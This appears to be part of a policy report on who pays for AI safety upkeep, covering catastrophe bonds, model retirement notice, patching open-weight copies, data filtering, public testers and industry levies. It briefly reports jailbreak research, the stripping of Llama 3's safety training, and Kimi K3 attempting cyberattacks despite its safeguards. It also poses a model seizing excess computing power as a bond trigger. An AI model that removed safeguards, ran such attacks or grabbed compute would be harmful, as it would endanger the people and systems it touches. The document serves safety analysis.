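Investors could also help pay for the damage from an AI disaster. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, much like a premium. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims do not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

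Investors want much more than a fair premium. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and add four to six times that for uncertainty, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. A $500 million bond would therefore cost Larkfield $50 million to $70 million a year, compared with a fair premium of $10 million.

The high price would make prevention more worthwhile. Reti and Weil want each developer's payments to depend on an independent safety index, built from tests and audits. If investors concluded from the index that Larkfield had cut its expected loss to 0.5 percent, and applied the same multiples, the cost would fall to between $12.5 million and $17.5 million. Larkfield would save at least $37.5 million, more than enough to pay for $14 million of upkeep. With an ordinary fair premium, the same reduction in expected loss would save only $7.5 million on the same amount of cover.

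Larkfield would still have little reason to issue the bond voluntarily, because upkeep and payments to investors would cost it at least $49 million a year, compared with $33 million without any cover. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make bonds a condition of a licence. The index would also have to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 0.5 percent one, which insurers also find hard.

The contract also has to define the disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more computing power than a set limit, would release the money quickly, but it might happen without serious harm, or not happen when hospitals were in trouble. Payment could also depend on total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible but make each developer pay for the others' mistakes.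 AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

Reti and Weil estimate that five leading developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, and that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The initial amount would cover at most a quarter of the cost of the hospital incident. Investors may also be harder to attract than for hurricane bonds, because a hurricane rarely affects the whole stock market, while an AI disaster would probably lower technology share prices just as the bonds lost their value. Investors could hedge by betting against those shares, but would want a higher return to cover the cost.

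## Retired models, open weights and public money

Warranties, fines and insurance work best while a company still earns money from a model. An old model may earn too little to cover its upkeep, and a free one may never have earned anything. A developer can switch off an old model that it hosts, but not the copies on other people's computers. Those copies will go without safety maintenance unless someone else pays for it.

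### How much notice customers get

Developers often retire hosted models. Anthropic does so to free computing capacity for new models, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and promises customers at least 60 days' notice. In August 2025, the page still gave six months as the general rule. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Microsoft, which sells many companies' models through its Foundry service, normally sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. Google announces changes model by model.

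| Supplier | Notice promised | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date normally set 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Existing customers only after 12 months |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies by model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |

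OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models, and a customer complained about this on its developer forum. Google told customers on September 18, 2026 that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. About six weeks later, it announced that it would retire two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Since December 1, Google has sent requests for those two models to newer ones and charged the newer models' prices.

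Developers that give notice before retiring a model don't necessarily keep updating it until then. Anthropic has a "legacy" stage in which a model stays on sale but no longer receives updates. The company could still improve the safety classifiers around a legacy model, but it doesn't promise to. Once a model is generally available, Microsoft keeps the weights fixed and patches only the software that runs them. If it finds a security problem in the model itself, it can retire the model early.

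### What retirement costs customers

A customer has to test the replacement. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's migration guide, warns that a new model can omit fields that other software expects, or use its tools in a different order, without triggering an error message. In the earlier example, the bank spent $50,000 testing each new version of Larkfield's model.

Even so, retirement is often cheaper than upkeep. Suppose five such banks still use an old Larkfield model and pay a combined $10 million a year. After serving costs and $10.3 million of upkeep, Larkfield loses $4.3 million a year on the model. Testing a replacement costs the five banks $250,000 in total. Keeping the old model for another year would be worthwhile only if it saved each bank more than $860,000. It might save that much if the replacement did not work and each bank had to rebuild its product.

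The replacement for a retired model can cost more to use. In the Google forum thread *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a developer described returning to a project after a break and finding that its cheap model would be discontinued in two months. Another user replied that the developer did not need to switch to the most expensive model.

When a company retires a model, some users lose one they are attached to. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had removed the model once before and restored it after complaints. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. OpenAI said business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3.

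When a company retires a model, researchers lose the chance to repeat old experiments on it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again one day. Storing the weights costs much less than maintaining a model, but the company would have to test an old model against years of new attacks before offering it again.

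OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing. These customers should ask whether the price includes new safety work.

### Paying for old Windows

Microsoft has long sold security updates for products it wants to retire. It stopped free support for most versions of Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, and now sells Extended Security Updates. *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024) lists the business price as $61 per computer for the first year, doubling each year for up to three years. A business that joins late must also pay for the years it missed. All three years cost $427 per computer. For Windows 7, the yearly prices were $25, $50 and $100, according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*.

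Other customers pay much less. Schools pay $1 per computer in the first year. Under Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, a household pays $30 once for up to ten computers, or nothing if it syncs its settings with Microsoft. Microsoft has extended the household offer by a year, to October 2027 (Jungco, *Windows 10 ESU Cheat Sheet*, August 2026).

These differences mostly reflect what each group is willing to pay. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that analyses Microsoft, argued that free updates would be best for everyone's security. Charging a household $30 brings in little money and may leave its computer unpatched, which attackers can then use against others.

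The yearly doubling pushes businesses to upgrade, but a price based only on costs might rise just as fast. Repairs to Larkfield's licensed model cost $3 million a year. If 50 hospitals still want repairs after the promised two years, each has to pay $60,000. If half of them leave every year, the price for the rest doubles each year, to $120,000 and then $240,000. The last few hospitals may stop paying for repairs but keep using the model.

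### The free patch during WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry spread around the world, locking computers for ransom. In March, Microsoft had fixed the weakness that WannaCry used, but only for versions of Windows it still supported. Owners of Windows XP, released in 2001, needed a custom support contract to get new fixes.

Microsoft released the XP patch to everyone the same day. In *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), it called this "highly unusual" and said it had considered the potential impact on customers and wanted to protect all of them. It released more patches for old systems in June, but told customers not to see this as a change of policy, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2017).

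Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that the attack affected at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. An outside researcher stopped the spread by activating a "kill switch" in the program. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

The British government paid £5.5 million for one year of Windows XP support and let the contract end in 2015, ITPro's *Gov ends £5.5m XP custom support contract* reported. After the WannaCry attack, the NHS got a new support deal that ran until June 2018, according to MSPoweruser's *3 months after WannaCry, NHS cries uncle, signs support contract*.

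Paying for patches to be written does little good unless someone also pays to install them, so spending £5.5 million a year might not have saved £92 million. Computer Weekly's *UK government, NHS and Windows XP support* argues that unpatched newer versions of Windows were the bigger problem. The security company Kaspersky estimated that about 98 percent of infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available for two months.

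Free emergency patches also create moral hazard, because fewer customers will pay $60,000 a year for repairs if they expect free help in a crisis. Larkfield could reduce this problem by collecting the money when it sells the licence, with a bond to guarantee the work.

### Why a fix does not reach downloaded copies

A downloaded model is a file on someone else's computer, and the developer usually can't update it remotely as it could a phone app. The developer can publish a better version, but each owner has to find out about it, download it and test it. Many people compress the model or retrain it for a special purpose, and a patch for the original may not work on these altered copies.

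A criminal who has a model's weights can refuse a safety patch or remove the safeguards already there. Dmitrii Volkov showed in *Badllama 3* (2024) that a single computer chip could strip the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in a minute and from a larger one in half an hour.

For honest users, the work falls to whoever runs the copy:

| Task | Original developer | Company hosting a copy | Business running its own copy |
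|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can test the model and publish the results | Can test its own service | Has to test its own product |
| Patching | Can publish a new version | Can update all its customers at once | Has to install the new version |
| Monitoring | Can see only its own service | Can see the requests it handles | Holds the only logs |
| Incident response | Can warn the public | Can block an account | Can disconnect its copy |

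Hosts don't all do the same amount of safety work. Anzen Research, a small group that audits AI models, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It found an active safety filter on Moonshot's own service but none on a copy hosted by another company, Together.

Competition is one reason a host might leave out the filter. Hosts of the same open model sell nearly the same product, so customers tend to choose on price and speed, and a host that skips screening can charge less.

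### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. This costs money once, before release, and protects every copy, including those whose owners never install a patch.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

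The share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the new one is still far more useful to a hacker. DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker who wanted a stronger free model could already get one. Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

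Results have been better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The protection largely held even after the researchers retrained the models on 300 million tokens of the dangerous text. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

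If Larkfield spent $500 million training a model, a filter that added 1 percent to the training cost would be a one-time expense of $5 million, compared with $40 million a year for the company's safety maintenance. That is a good purchase for an open model. But a filter covers only dangers the developer thought of before training. It doesn't stop a chatbot from leaking account details or fix a fault discovered two years later.

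### Outside testers and repairers

Supporters of open release argue that it also brings in help, since anyone can test an open model without permission, inspect its weights and publish a repair. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that jailbreak strings designed using open models often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models too. The developers of those closed models learned about a weakness from research they had not paid for, although attackers could read the same paper.

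Outside organizations can also share safety tools. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free online safety software, began in 2025 with more than $27 million from technology companies and charities. It worked with OpenAI on an open-weight safety classifier that any host can use.

Companies that host the same open model could save a lot of money by sharing red-teaming. If 20 of them each spent as much on it as Larkfield does, they would spend $120 million a year in total, mostly on finding the same faults. One shared team might do most of the work for $6 million a year. But that team could easily go unfunded, as has happened with ordinary open-source software.

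### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers announced a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable. The faulty code had been public for about two years, so letting anyone inspect it had not been enough to catch the flaw quickly.

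OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances. Contract work brought in less than $1 million every year and mostly served the customers who paid for it. Only one person worked on the project full time.

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded large technology companies to each pay $100,000 a year for three years into a fund for neglected software. The first companies promised $3.9 million in total, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

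In a 2020 study, computer scientist James Walden compared OpenSSL before and after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month, the code was simpler, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden points out that a low number of known faults may only mean that nobody is looking. Money was probably not the only cause of the improvement, because Heartbleed also attracted volunteers and attention.

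In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, another response to Heartbleed. This free service feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

### German public money and AI company money

Germany spends tax money on shared software. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, had invested more than €23 million in 60 projects by late 2024. It gave €1 million to GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, and €686,400 to the operating system FreeBSD. The agency pays for routine work such as better testing and faster releases. It is easy to check whether a project has done this work, but much harder to count the attacks the work prevented.

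AI companies have become donors partly because their models find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. In January 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to two open-source security programmes at the Linux Foundation. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos model for finding and fixing flaws in important software, along with $4 million in donations.

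The $12.5 million is thousands of times what OpenSSL used to get in yearly donations, but it is a tiny amount for the companies that gave it. Free use of a model is less useful than cash to a project that needs someone to review its patches. Most of this money goes to ordinary software, not to maintaining open-weight models.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, which is more than twice what Larkfield spends on all its safety maintenance. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

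Both institutes have found faults that developers then repaired. In 2025, the American testers found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported that its experts found a universal jailbreak for one model in about 10 minutes and for another, released six months later, after more than seven hours.

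The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot released it as a service but before the planned publication of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). TechInformed reports that K3 did not take control of a program in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and a later fix would not reach every copy.

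Public testing can also replace private spending. Under the earlier formula, Larkfield would spend $23 million on upkeep if it bore a quarter of the harm from an incident. If the government did $10 million of equally useful work for free, Larkfield would cut its budget to $13 million. The model would be no safer, and taxpayers would have saved Larkfield $10 million.

Public money does much more good where the developer would spend nothing. With no upkeep, the $2,000 million hospital incident has a 20 percent chance of happening each year. Government work worth $10 million would cut that chance to about 7 percent and the expected harm from $400 million to $147 million a year. Old and open models are therefore better targets for public money than a popular new model whose developer already has a red team. The benefit depends on someone installing the repairs, and it may be smaller for open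 models because criminals can refuse the repairs.

### Unpaid researchers

Volunteers also test models. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions, for a total of about 1,900 hours. At the $60 an hour used for Larkfield's staff, that time would have cost about $112,000. The organisers still had to build the system and judge the results.

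Independent researchers who report faults take more risk. Many developers' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher can lose an account for doing useful work. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Such a promise would cost a developer very little, but the developer would also need staff to read the reports and fix the faults. Few volunteers will keep retesting a four-year-old model.

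### Free-riding and a levy

Free-riding means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. Suppose a shared red team for 20 hosts costs $6 million a year and saves each host $1 million a year. The total benefit is $20 million, but no host would pay for the team alone. If all 20 share the cost, each pays $300,000 and gains $700,000. A host that refuses to pay can still use the published fixes and gains the full $1 million. If fewer than six hosts pay, each payer's share is more than the $1 million it saves, and the team loses its funding.

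A levy, a compulsory charge on an industry, solves this by making everyone pay. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide profit to cover the cost of supervising them. The first year's fees came to about €45 million. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had. A levy on AI profits would have the same problem, since Anthropic had an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026.

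A levy on revenue would be more reliable. At 0.1 percent, Larkfield would pay $1 million a year. Customers would probably bear most of the cost, as with legally required upkeep, and the price of a 2-cent request would rise by about 0.002 cents. A fixed charge for each developer would hurt small companies more.

Politicians might spend the money from a safety maintenance levy on something else. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI companies could pay the government perhaps 3 percent of their revenue, which would cost Larkfield $30 million a year, but he wanted the money to help people who lose work to AI. The levy would need rules reserving part of it for old and open models.

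A flat levy, like an insurance premium based on revenue, gives Larkfield no extra reason to be careful. Regulators could charge more for models with many unfixed faults, but that might discourage developers from looking for faults.

A levy is hardest to collect on open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to tax, and one based in another country may refuse to pay. Governments could collect the levy from hosts instead, including foreign hosts that sell to local customers. Businesses that use hosted open models would help pay for the models' upkeep, but people who run copies on their own machines would still pay nothing.
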